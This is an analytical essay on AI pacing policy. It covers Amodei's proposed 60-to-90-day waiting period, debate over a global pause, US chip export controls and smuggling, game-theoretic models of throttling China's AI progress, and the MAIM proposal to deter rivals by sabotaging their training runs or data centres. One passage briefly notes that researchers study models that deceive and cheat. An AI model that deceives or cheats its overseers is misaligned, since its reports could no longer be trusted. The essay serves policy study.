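The government could block internal training and use as well as commercial releases, which closes the gap in the June plan. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports this power on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. He expects the decisions to be contentious because the science of measuring these risks is immature, but he would still trust the government more than the companies. For the fifth principle, his group would prefer to cap the compute that companies use for AI research, a limit that does not depend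 on anyone judging correctly whether a model is safe.

Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and does not want compliance with a federal law to protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but criticizes much else in Amodei's essay.

### What a waiting period would buy

The speed limit is the most concrete of the five. Amodei suggests that a company with a significantly more capable model should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could later extend this period substantially. The wait would give evaluators time to find out whether the new model was trustworthy before it shaped the next one. A ban on all use of AI to improve AI would be hard to defend, because companies have done this in small ways for years, for example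 by having AI write code that filters training data.

Using his group's forecasting model, Lifland estimates that the 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. He makes the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Both estimates are very uncertain.

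The second delay is probably longer because AI would be doing most of the research by then, so working with an older model would slow the work more. In practice both delays might be shorter, since Amodei's rule covers only models that are significantly more capable. A company could avoid the rule by making many small improvements, unless the law counted them together.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland expects that keeping it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. He calls this "non-negligible" and thinks the practice is useful in itself. Anthropic has also postponed its next pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training a new model, by six weeks. In his group's model, this delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate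 he thinks is slightly too low. The delay is short because research continues during the six weeks, so the company can start the later run with better methods.

If China kept going at full speed, the full waiting period of 3.5 to 5 months would use up most of a six-month lead. So Amodei's domestic rule is about as strong as his own limit allows, unless the export controls work or China slows down too.

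### "Undesirable", and then "we should try"

In the November essay Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Six days later, on 6 December, he posted that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that both should join "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He thought the chances of such a pause were "very low", particularly the chances of keeping it in place for long, but wrote that "we should try". International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes the post.

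Amodei's two statements more or less agree about feasibility, since a pause with a very low chance of happening is close to infeasible. They conflict about desirability, unless in November he meant only a pause without China. His three reasons against a pause then were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. The first reason would disappear if China joined. The other two would remain, because a global pause would delay cures as much as an American one, and companies have less need to stop if they can build AI safely at a slower pace.

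The most likely explanation is that the first reason always mattered most to him. That would fit both the Anthropic Institute's report in June and his view in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He opposed pausing alone throughout, but a reader of the November essay would reasonably have concluded that he opposed any pause, including the one he endorsed the following week.

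The December post matters less for his actual plan, because he considers a different scenario more realistic. In that scenario, democracies pace AI through strong regulation, while chip controls, better security and a crackdown on distillation slow China enough to make this feasible. China also slows itself a little, because the Communist Party sees AI as a political threat, much as it saw its own technology industry. There is also some negotiated restraint, such as on incident hotlines and the most horrific military uses of AI.

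This scenario involves very little bargaining, since China would not have to promise to train smaller models or admit inspectors, and the United States would not have to offer China anything. That makes it much easier to bring about than a treaty and mostly avoids the problem of cheating. But without such promises, nothing would hold China to the slower pace once it could make enough chips of its own.

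News reports differ on how much time Amodei thinks each option would gain. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), a Reuters story, says a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) says the combined slowdown could gain one or two years, but only in an optimistic scenario, with a smaller chance of more. If EconoTimes is right, Amodei thinks the slowdown, the easier route, might gain nearly as much time as a short pause, which would explain why he puts most of his effort into it.

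### Whether a year or two is enough

Lifland calls the November essay a step in the right direction but much too weak. He thinks it will take many years to learn, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI helps with the research. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a domestic slowdown cannot gain enough time, and an international agreement is probably necessary. His group would pause first and then negotiate. He objects that Amodei says little about international coordination and seems to think the United States could make the risks very small without it.

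Amodei would reply that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI. He thinks researchers can now learn a great deal from models that actually deceive and cheat, which they could not do in 2023. Mowshowitz accepts that careful work makes a difference and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models, but he doubts that this will carry over to superintelligence. He also has little faith in Amodei's "race to the top", in which Anthropic's good practices attract staff and customers, and competitors copy them. For this to work well, Anthropic has to stay near the front, which speeds up the race to build AI, and Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

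Nobody knows how long alignment will take, but the plan has a problem even on Amodei's own estimate. He wants an extra year or two, and a lead of several months cannot provide that by itself. In the arithmetic above, a six-month lead yields a full extra year only if China slows by a quarter while the United States halves its pace. So he needs either very effective controls on China or global coordination, which he treats as the least likely of his steps.

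### Who benefits, and who decides

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but finds that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic. The government would require competitors to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses, while Anthropic was ahead of these competitors and preparing to go public, which it did on 19 November. In Global Times, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University likewise argues that the restrictions on China would protect Anthropic.

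The plan would leave Anthropic in a good position. Amodei himself says one benefit of coordinated pacing is that developers would not have to sacrifice commercial advantage. But some parts of the plan would cost the company money. It would still be liable for harm caused by its negligence, states could impose stricter rules on it, and a regulator could block its best model. The 14-day wait would also cost it a little. A company's interest in a policy is a good reason to check its argument carefully, but we can't tell from that interest whether a slowdown is necessary.

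Karpf also objects that an industry should not police itself. Embedded supervisors work in banking because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. Without such enforcement, he expects evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. The evaluators would sit beside Anthropic's staff, do similar work for perhaps a fifth of the pay, and eventually apply for jobs there. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

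Karpf's criticism of voluntary evaluators is strong, but it is less fair to Amodei's whole position. In June Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, and in his September essay he called on governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. The November principles would turn all of this into law. Until Congress passes such a law, though, Karpf's description is mostly accurate, because Anthropic set the 14 days itself and can choose to stop.

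Shultz likes the idea of evaluators but thinks the founder of a technology company should not be recommending foreign policy, especially a policy that worsens relations with the country whose cooperation matters most. Amodei can only make recommendations, and the US government decides whether to sell chips or open talks. But his advice on China is harder to separate from his advice on safety than Shultz would like, because Amodei accepts that American companies may slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. Any proposal to slow them further is therefore also a proposal about China.

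## Chip export controls as the source of leverage over China

Amodei wants to slow China down without its consent, mainly through export controls, which already exist. Since October 2022 the United States has limited China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These controls have left China with far less computing power than the United States, but China's best models are still only months behind.

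### What the controls cover

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory beside each processor. Chip factories also depend on a few equipment makers, including Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines.

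Washington can reach most of this supply chain through its foreign direct product rule, which requires an American licence for foreign goods made with certain American technology. Some allies have also adopted their own controls. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, so Chinese chipmakers use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These print with light of a longer wavelength, so factories have to expose the finest layers several times, which costs more and spoils more chips. Anthropic says China also cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale.

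### Four years of changing rules

The first rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia soon designed versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection test, which brought those chips under the rule. Nvidia then made the H20, which does far fewer calculations per second but has fast memory and runs trained models well. In December 2024 the department added high-bandwidth memory to the export controls.

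US policy was less consistent over the next two years. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of licences for AI chips. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, as described in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Trump administration also stopped sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

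In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than it had been allowed to sell there before, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case. Nvidia had to route the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

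In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). One obstacle was that Beijing required its own import licences. It let the first deliveries through to ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. James understood each company's allowance to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

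Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in a single quarter, but in November it announced that it had stopped shipping them (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*), although Washington still allows the sales.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, American law restricted the sale of chips but not their use over the internet, so a Chinese company could legally rent Nvidia's best chips in a Malaysian data centre. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia.

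A rule that took effect on 19 November closes most of this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800 and the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. Frontier training runs use tens of thousands of such chips. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't avoid the rule by dividing a training run between them.

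The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises research by the chip analysts of that name, companies have since delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese labs may move training to China and use foreign data centres to run their finished models.

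The administration was divided over its own policy. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, though BIS normally writes such rules itself. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* had reported that Kessler was pressing his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress may take some of these decisions away from the administration. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes three bills that House and Senate leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century:

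- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also cover remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sold abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and give allies 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

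None of the bills was law in early December 2026. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, approved them on 3 December. But IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might slip to 2027. Attaching the bills to the defence bill doesn't guarantee that they will become law either. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got Congress to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act.

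The MATCH Act is the hardest of the three for allies to accept. China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the act could put up to $9 billion of the company's sales at risk. Negotiators have since softened the bill, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China rather than face an outright ban. The Dutch government still wants to stop the bill because it thinks the Netherlands should decide what Dutch companies export. The United States therefore shares this part of its leverage with allies, and pushing them too hard could damage relations with countries it needs for any coalition.

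### How far behind China is in chips

Anthropic cites an analysis of Nvidia's and Huawei's plans, which found that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The second figure is lower because Nvidia is growing faster, so it doesn't mean that Huawei will make less. The comparison leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves and chips from Huawei's Chinese competitors.

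Data centres show a similar gap. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. This suggests that China would find it hard to match the biggest American training runs at a single site. It doesn't measure the gap in total computing capacity between the two countries, since China could spread its chips over more buildings.

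The best recent evidence against export controls as a source of leverage comes from DeepSeek. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026) reports the company's claim that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. This shows that Chinese chips can serve a modern model. It is weaker evidence that China can train a frontier model on them, because training usually needs thousands of chips working together for weeks, while serving users can be split among many small, separate groups of chips. Still, every Huawei chip used to serve users frees an Nvidia chip for training.

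### Smuggling and distillation

China also has many chips it was not supposed to get. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached the country. If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is about a million chips, or ten times the largest H200 allowance that James reports for a single company. Anthropic points to a case in which American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips.

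Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to insist that nobody was diverting his company's chips to China, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first such admission. Nvidia denies that it knowingly sold to companies that diverted chips.

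Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, gets around the controls without smuggling and saves a lab much of the expensive experimentation that went into the original. Anthropic says Chinese labs have created thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill American models. It quotes a former ByteDance researcher who said labs use distillation to avoid building their own systems for producing training data. Chip controls can reduce distillation slightly, since the lab still needs chips to train on the answers, but American companies have to stop most of it themselves by detecting the accounts. Anthropic wants the law to state clearly that this kind of distillation is illegal.

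Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and blames smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation for how close Chinese models remain. This may well be true, but it makes the claim of success hard to test, because a growing gap would count as success and a small one could be blamed on the loopholes. The remote-access rule should provide a better test. If foreign data centres mattered as much as Anthropic thinks, Chinese labs should fall further behind during 2027, unless they replace the lost computing power with smuggled chips.

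### What a lead of a few months is worth

To see what Anthropic's estimate of a lead of "at least several months" might mean, take a lag of seven months purely as an illustration. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of software task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, is doubling about every 3.6 months. A model that is m months behind can therefore do tasks shorter by a factor of

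2^(m/3.6).

A seven-month lead multiplies the length of the tasks a model can do by about 3.9. The best public models in METR's tests can independently do tasks that take a person up to 27 hours, which is most of a working week. A model seven months behind would manage tasks of about seven hours, or roughly a day's work.

The same seven-month lag meant a factor of only two in March 2025, when METR first published the trend and the doubling time was about seven months. Anthropic's target of a 12- to 24-month lead would now mean a factor of about 10 to 100. These numbers assume that the trend continues and that Chinese models follow the same path, only later. They also measure performance on software tasks, so a tenfold advantage would not mean a tenfold advantage in military strength.

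A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic's target is at least consistent with the gap in chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If American computing power quadrupled every year, that gap would equal about 21 months of growth. The actual lag in models is much shorter, which suggests that Chinese labs use their chips efficiently, learn a lot from American work, or have more chips than the official figures show. Efficiency would be the most worrying explanation for supporters of the controls, because tighter enforcement would do little about it.

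### Whether the controls help China's chip industry

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. He was rejecting the idea that America wins if other countries depend on its technology, on the grounds that what the buyer can do with a product matters more than who made it. The comparison exaggerates the danger of any one sale, since a single bomb can destroy a city, while a shipment of chips adds to a large stock that China already has and uses mostly for business. But it is a fair objection to the claim that market share is a benefit in itself.

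Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and experience. In his account, developers then write their software for Huawei's chips, and America loses the business and the influence. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. In April 2026, in an interview that Technopolis News quotes, he said that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Huang has an even stronger commercial interest in this question than Amodei. By December 2026, facing angry senators, he said he supported Senator Jim Banks's AI OVERWATCH Act. Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the senator's earlier bill.

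The argument that export controls help Chinese chipmakers works much better against controls on chips than against controls on equipment. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, but a ban on ASML's machines limits how many chips Huawei can make for them. Huawei currently seems to be limited by supply. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who said access to restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect and did not think imports would slow China's push for self-sufficiency. If he is right, selling those chips would give Chinese labs more computing power without doing Huawei much harm.

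The H200 episode also weakens Huang's case. Washington offered the chips, and Beijing admitted them slowly and kept most of them off the mainland. This suggests that the Chinese government will not let its companies become dependent on Nvidia again, even when Washington allows it. Four years of controls may be one reason for this, so Huang could have been right in 2022 about the controls' effect. But lifting them now would probably not restore the influence he wants.

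Some people also expect a shortage of chips to make Chinese researchers more inventive. Anthropic replies that the experiments needed to find better algorithms also take a lot of computing power, and that this will matter more as AI does more of the research. Anthropic is probably right about the overall pace of discovery. But a lab with few chips still has a stronger reason to look for methods that save computing power, and anyone can use those methods once the lab publishes them.

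### Controls that nobody intends to lift

At the hearing with Huang, Scott said that both parties were "of one mind" on national security, and he said of chip sales to China: "That door must be locked. The key must be thrown away" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). That position is sensible for someone who only wants to keep China behind, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to use the controls to get an agreement.

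The first payoff table shows why. Suppose the controls take 15 points from Beijing whatever it does. If Washington slows, racing now gives Beijing −5 instead of 10, and slowing gives it −15 instead of 0, so racing is still 10 points better. A penalty changes Beijing's decision only if Washington removes it when Beijing slows down.

Permanent controls could still have some effect by making China less likely to win. If they cut its chance of being first from 50% to 20% when both countries race, its expected score from racing falls from −9 to about −20. That serious loss might make China more interested in talks. But −20 is still better than the −28 it gets by slowing down while the United States races, so China would have no reason to stop first.

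Supporters of permanent controls can answer that the United States has other things to offer, such as medicines or promises about security. Amodei's position is less absolute than Scott's, since China could in principle get chips by joining his coalition. However, the Communist Party is very unlikely to accept the conditions.

Washington has already traded relief from the controls, though not for anything related to AI safety. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the resumption of H20 sales to China in 2025 to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes the H200 licences as part of an agreement between Washington and Beijing, and the American government took its 25% cut. Washington can clearly offer relief from the controls, but an administration that wants a safety agreement will have less to offer if that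 relief has already been traded for something else.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would make it harder to bargain with chip exports. A president could not offer China Blackwell chips for at least 18 months without going back to Congress, and by mid-2028 those chips would be old. The ban would make the threat to withhold chips more credible, while making a promise to supply them less credible. But Beijing has little reason to trust a promise that a president can cancel alone, since the rules have changed several times since 2025, sometimes within months. If Congress wrote the conditions for lifting the controls into law, China might believe them more readily.

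Chips are also an awkward reward, because supplying them reduces the lead that made the offer possible. If Washington gives China enough chips to matter, Washington can't easily take them back, and China can use them to catch up as soon as the agreement breaks down. Renting China computing power in foreign data centres would be safer, since Washington could cut off access after a breach. The November rule gives it the legal means to do that, but Beijing would know this and would probably value the offer less.

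## Proposals to threaten China's AI progress in order to get a deal

Simon Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, want the United States to threaten China's AI progress, then drop the threat if both countries agree to slow down. The subtitle of their October 2026 article, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", describes this exchange.

The two used to argue for cooperation without mentioning threats. In March 2025, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* called cooperation the rational response to a strong Chinese model. A month later, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* proposed that both countries back a single lab, which would be the best in the world. A shared lab would leave neither country in second place, but a pacing deal in which both slow down equally would preserve the American lead. China would therefore sign a pacing deal only if it let China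 close some of the gap or compensated it in another way.

The mildest way to slow China's AI progress is to tighten chip controls, for example by stopping foreign engineers from repairing China's chipmaking machines. The United States already restricts many chip sales and most large chip rentals, so it can threaten to tighten these rules or offer to relax them. The most extreme option is sabotage of Chinese data centres.

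Any such threat depends on the United States being well ahead. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect China to win if America slows down misread Beijing's capabilities. (The missile gap was a nonexistent Soviet lead that Americans feared in the late 1950s.) If he is right, Washington has more time to negotiate.

### The range of possible deals

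Suppose that slowing down together is worth 100 points in total, and the terms of the deal determine how the United States and China divide them. A larger share for China could mean more chips, more say over the rules or permission to narrow the gap. If there is no deal, both race. The United States values the race at 60 points and China values it at 45. These add up to more than 100 because each side is optimistic about winning. The United States will give China at most 40 points, and China will accept no less than 45, so they cannot agree.

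Now Washington credibly threatens to throttle China's AI progress if the talks fail, which lowers the value of no deal for China to 20. Both sides prefer any deal that gives China a share between 20 and 40 to no deal. China might get 30, which is less than it expected from an unhindered race but more than it would get if Washington carried out the threat.

This assumes that throttling does not itself benefit Washington. If throttling also makes an American victory more likely, and so raises the value of no deal to Washington from 60 to 75, the range shrinks to between 20 and 25. At 85, no range is left, because Washington would rather keep throttling China than offer anything Beijing could accept. Throttling is therefore most useful for bargaining when it hurts China a lot and helps the United States only a little, but China may then doubt that Washington would carry it out.

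China also has to believe that Washington will stop. Let q be Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington keeps its word. If Washington breaks it, and throttles China after China has slowed its own labs, China gets only 10, which is worse than refusing the deal. Beijing therefore accepts a share s only if

qs + 10(1 − q) ≥ 20,

which means that s must be at least 10 + 10/q.

| | Least China would accept | Most Washington would give | Possible deals |
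|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 45 | 40 | None |
| Threat, and China fully trusts the promise | 20 | 40 | 20 to 40 |
| Threat, and China gives the promise an even chance | 30 | 40 | 30 to 40 |
| Threat, and China gives the promise one chance in four | 50 | 40 | None |

The range disappears once q falls below one in three. If Beijing is certain that the United States will hold it back even if it signs, no promised share is large enough to make signing worthwhile, because signing is worth 10 and refusing is worth 20.

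### Why Beijing might doubt the promise

The American debate gives Beijing several reasons to set q low. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (2026) recommends "maximum pressure" because China is unlikely to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety. Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wants Washington to reject any exchange of chips for safety commitments, as it did in 2024. At the Geneva talks that year, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent foreign policy experts who hoped to get the export controls lifted.

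Many supporters of talks between the two countries also dislike such a trade. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would keep export controls out of the discussion. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, writes that existential risks "can't become bargaining chips". A president who agreed to stop throttling China's AI progress in exchange for a deal on pacing might therefore find few people at home to defend it.

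Washington also has not settled what its controls are for. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes a choice between trading them away and enforcing them strictly, and considers a middle path more likely. Partial enforcement would weaken the threat without making the promise to lift the controls more credible. Controls also weaken over time. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) describes how CoCom, through which Western countries restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc, weakened its enforcement and encouraged members to defect as it grew. The Soviet Union still got key technologies. If Beijing expects the same of today's controls, it may prefer to wait rather than make a deal.

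Some people in China also doubt that the Americans want a fair deal. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), Mark Beall describes meeting Communist Party advisers and AI lab directors in Beijing. When he mentioned how long the United States and the Soviet Union took to build toward nuclear coordination, his counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt at containment. The Chinese experts whom Qi (2026) quotes in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* think that Americans who want a slowdown and Americans who reject one both mean to contain China. If the Chinese government believes this, it will expect Washington to hold China back even if it signs a deal.

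### Making the promise easier to believe

One remedy is to make betrayal less harmful to China. Patell and Guest examine promises of restraint meant to prevent war, and they think that partly increasing a rival's confidence might be enough to do so. Such promises could also help with bargaining. In the example above, if China expected 15 points after a broken promise instead of 10, the range would remain until q fell below one in five.

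Another option is an exchange that either side can stop. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the weaker side gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal can hold without outside enforcement because neither side wants to lose what the other provides. But when the rewards for being first are high, it works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. That condition matters a great deal here, because anyone who expects AI to decide who dominates the world thinks the rewards are enormous.

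Even under a good deal, China might keep some protection in case the United States broke its promises. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021), a formal model of bargaining, shows that a rising power might keep a costly trade barrier because it leaves a declining rival with less to gain from attacking. Beijing could have a similar reason to go on limiting imports of Nvidia's chips and paying for its own industry, since relying on American chips would make it easier for the United States to hold China back again. Washington would be wrong to take these policies as proof that China planned to cheat.

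China Books Review's *Before parity* (2026) doubts that credible talks on control are possible until Beijing has comparable models. It suggests smaller reciprocal promises in the meantime. When a country's new model crossed an agreed threshold, others would get time to strengthen their defences, and China would owe the same restraint if it took the lead. The United States could also let selected Chinese firms have Anthropic's engineers check their software with Mythos, which would give China something valuable without giving it the model.

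### Mutual sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang start from a harsher threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They argue that a superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. It would perhaps corrupt training runs and, if that failed, destroy data centres. Each side would know this and hold back. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

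Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) set out the reasoning and answer their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. A state with the only superintelligence might develop weapons that cancelled out everyone else's nuclear deterrent, and its rivals could not rely on a promise never to use them. The rivals would also have the means to act, because data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, security at most AI labs is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting the data centres, labs and chip supply would take time and money that a country in a race would rather spend on AI.

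The main difference from throttling is that the weaker side can make this threat too. Racing ahead to gain bargaining power is therefore dangerous, but a Chinese threat could also make a deal easier to reach. Suppose the threat lowers the value of no deal to Washington from 60 points to 45. Washington would then be willing to give China up to 55 points, so a deal is possible even if Beijing sees only a one in four chance that Washington will keep its promise. Being able to sabotage an American project would also let China punish a broken promise, which should raise q.

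*Superintelligence Strategy* separately proposes non-proliferation measures aimed at terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips, protect the best models from theft and press companies to build safeguards against misuse. The US and China would both benefit from keeping such models away from terrorists, so cooperating on these measures would require less trust than a deal on pacing. Tracking chips would also help each country monitor the other.

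### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither side launches a nuclear attack because the other could still retaliate. Under MAIM, however, a state attacks before its rival has finished, which Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare to American attempts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that retaliation is not MAIM's core mechanism.

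Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that retaliation would be less reliable than under MAD, and that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Wildeford titled his piece *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence comes from the expectation that a project will fail, and that a project can fail whether or not anyone identifies the saboteur.

The threat of sabotage may not deter a state from pursuing its AI project. A team led by the RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman argues that the state loses the project whether rivals sabotage it or it stops voluntarily, so it may as well continue in case the sabotage fails. This is a serious objection, because even a 20% chance that the sabotage fails could be attractive if the prize is world domination.

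Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even against a state it fails to deter. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and threats aimed at the riskiest kinds of research might push it towards safer ones. They also doubt that a state would race regardless of the consequences if it expected rivals to keep escalating. These are good reasons to expect some delay, but they mostly support a long contest of sabotage and defence rather than the deterrence that MAIM promised.

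### Knowing when to act

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that any such scheme needs a stage of AI progress that rivals can detect and interrupt early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose setting the redline at fully autonomous AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion". That is sensible, but an outsider would find it hard to detect. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a spy would have to work out how much people still contribute.

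AI Frontiers argues that the proposal understates the problem of observing a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes war more likely but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence. They are right, but poor visibility still undermines the deterrent, because a state that cannot see what its rival is doing may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

The speed of AI progress makes this harder. David Abecassis thinks autonomous research might lead to superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that most projections gave months to years, and that inspections could support earlier redlines if necessary. AI progress has since accelerated, so earlier redlines now look more important. But inspections need cooperation. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with espionage, then accept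 inspections because each fears what the other might be hiding.

They also think a redline can be somewhat vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a national blackout is obvious, and a government can decide how to respond after it happens. With AI, the government has to decide beforehand, based on spies' estimates of another country's research.

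### The incentive to strike early

Waiting is usually safe under mutual assured destruction (MAD) as long as enough weapons would survive an attack, but a state that waits under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) may lose its only chance to sabotage a rival's project. Each side therefore has a reason to act on weak evidence, and a side that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its work.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose several ways to reduce this danger. States would agree on a ladder of responses, so that a small act of sabotage would serve as a warning before a larger one. They would also avoid fortifying data centres in ways that looked like preparation for a bid for dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes building data centres far from cities. Rehman's team calls the threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would be self-defence against a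 bid for total power. Beijing could justify attacking an American lab in the same way, so the argument is unlikely to calm a crisis.

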